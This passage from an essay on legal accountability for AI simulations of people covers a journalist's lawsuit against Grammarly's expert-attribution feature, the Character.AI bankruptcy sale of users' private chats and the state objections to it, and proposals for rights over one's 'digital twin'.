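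The journalist Julia Angwin, one of the named experts, sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a New York federal court on 11 March 2026. FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026) reports that she proposed to represent hundreds of others in a class action and put their combined damages at more than $5 million. In the complaint, she accuses the company of using experts' published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give", according to *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors*.

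Angwin objects to the quality of the advice as well as the use of the name. In LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026), Angwin says the edits made sentences "worse, more complex". This is a complaint about misrepresentation, which can damage an editor's reputation. But the legal basis for the lawsuit is the use of the name, because New York has long barred businesses from using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. Angwin would have had a much weaker case if Grammarly had attributed the same bad edits to "an award-winning investigative journalist" without using Angwin's name.

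Grammarly withdrew the feature after a public backlash, before any judge had ruled. Reports from March 2026 describe a proposed class action, so a court would still have to decide whether Angwin could represent the others and whether the company broke the law.

Publicity worked quickly as a sanction, but it relied on having readers. The television critic Maureen Ryan could expect colleagues to share *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (Ryan, 2026), in which she objected that companies leave it to "the people harmed" to stop them. An obscure academic might never have discovered the feature. Withdrawing the feature also didn't correct the advice users had already received under the experts' names.

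### Forty-two attorneys general and 21 million accounts

The users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, had much less chance to defend themselves. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

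Users had told Character.AI's "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a federal filing in which a chatbot promised to share nothing "without your explicit permission". The company's privacy policy was ambiguous and suggested that it could sell at least some chats.

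Character.AI was selling these people's data, and the states did not allege that it was selling simulations of them. But the chats would make more revealing twins than any two-hour interview. Under the original terms, the buyer could have built such twins or sold the chats to someone who would. The buyer also would not have had to honour deletion requests, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

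The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company was incorporated the day before Character.AI selected its bid, and that the company asked the court to keep its financial backer secret. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that were sensitive or that users had written as minors. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

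Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal data would conflict with the company's privacy policy, a judge can approve it only after appointing a privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing, and not if someone shows that it would violate other laws. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the court appointed an ombudsman at the states' urging. The backer of the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was also revealed to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog then dropped their objections to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

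Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Under the announced terms, the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and state regulators continue to resist it, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

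The attorneys general probably had a lot to do with the exclusion of minors. The exclusion is a success for surrogate accountability, because few teenagers could have filed an objection in a Delaware bankruptcy court. But someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account, and the announced exclusion doesn't clearly cover what they wrote as a child. Adults' chats about suicide or illness will still transfer.

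The attorneys general also can't know what each user wants. Character.AI says user data is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and many will be glad of that. Others would rather lose them than let a new owner have them. The company has reminded users that they can delete their accounts or export their data, but someone who left the service years ago may not have heard about the sale. The court could respect both groups by allowing an account to be transferred only if its owner agrees.

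Deleting chats wouldn't settle what happens to models already trained on them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows how the company built the models. If the judge approves the sale first, it may be hard to recover a model that turns out to have been built with unlawfully collected data.

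The states had this opportunity only because Character.AI was bankrupt, which meant a public auction, published terms and a judge who could refuse the sale. A solvent company could have sold the same chats privately, and the attorneys general might have learned of it only afterwards.

### Proposals for rights over one's twin

In *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) propose that people should have "dominion" over the data behind their twins. A person could exclude others, authorise particular uses and share in the profits. Data would be private unless its subject chose to release it, and the law would treat unauthorised duplication as identity theft. Jurcys co-founded a company that develops personal-data technology, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

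Dominion would help Tomás, because researchers would need his permission before cloning him. But ownership is a poor fit for a twin. Maria's interview also describes her mother, and her emails contain her sister's replies, so several people could claim the same data. Owners can also sell, so a panel member who needed money might sign away her twin for $60. She would then be worse off than under the GDPR, which lets her withdraw consent whatever she has signed.

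A stronger objection from researchers is that a universal veto would distort studies of misinformation, just as a consent requirement would, and that politicians could use it to block tests of whether chatbots describe them fairly. Exempting studies that publish only group results would address much of this concern, if researchers kept individual clones secure and deleted them afterwards.

Free expression also limits a simulated person's rights. Novelists invent dialogue for presidents, and columnists predict how senators will vote. A general right to forbid false predictions would make much of this unlawful, and powerful people would be the first to use it. The GDPR already requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism, art and academic writing where needed. A right over twins should include similar exemptions and apply most strictly when an operator presents a twin's words as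 the person's own or uses them to make a decision about that person.

Even a well-drafted right is hard to enforce against a twin that nobody knows about. Anyone with a transcript and a chatbot can make one in minutes and leave no public trace. Lawmakers could achieve more by regulating the organisations that rely on twins, because organisations are easier to find. The law could require a bank or council that uses a twin of a named person to tell her, keep the answers it relied on and attach her reply to them. Private misuse would continue, but she would learn about the uses most likely to affect her life.

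None of this would help the older woman, since she has no twin. *Habeas Ex Machina*, the essay that comes closest to her problem, argues that European data protection law may fail people harmed by statistical profiles, because the data describe a possible person rather than the real one. It proposes a public "fiduciary" who would audit models and sue on these people's behalf. Courts could then order a company to delete a harmful profile, isolate it from live systems or mark it as disputed.

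The proposal is openly speculative, and its fiduciary would step in only when a synthetic profile closely matched a real citizen, but the older woman needs someone who can act for a whole group. An official with the power to demand the health department's simulation and to survey a hundred patients could discover the error without her having to prove anything. The official could then have the 95% figure marked as disputed wherever the department had used it, and require the department to reconsider its decision on online booking.
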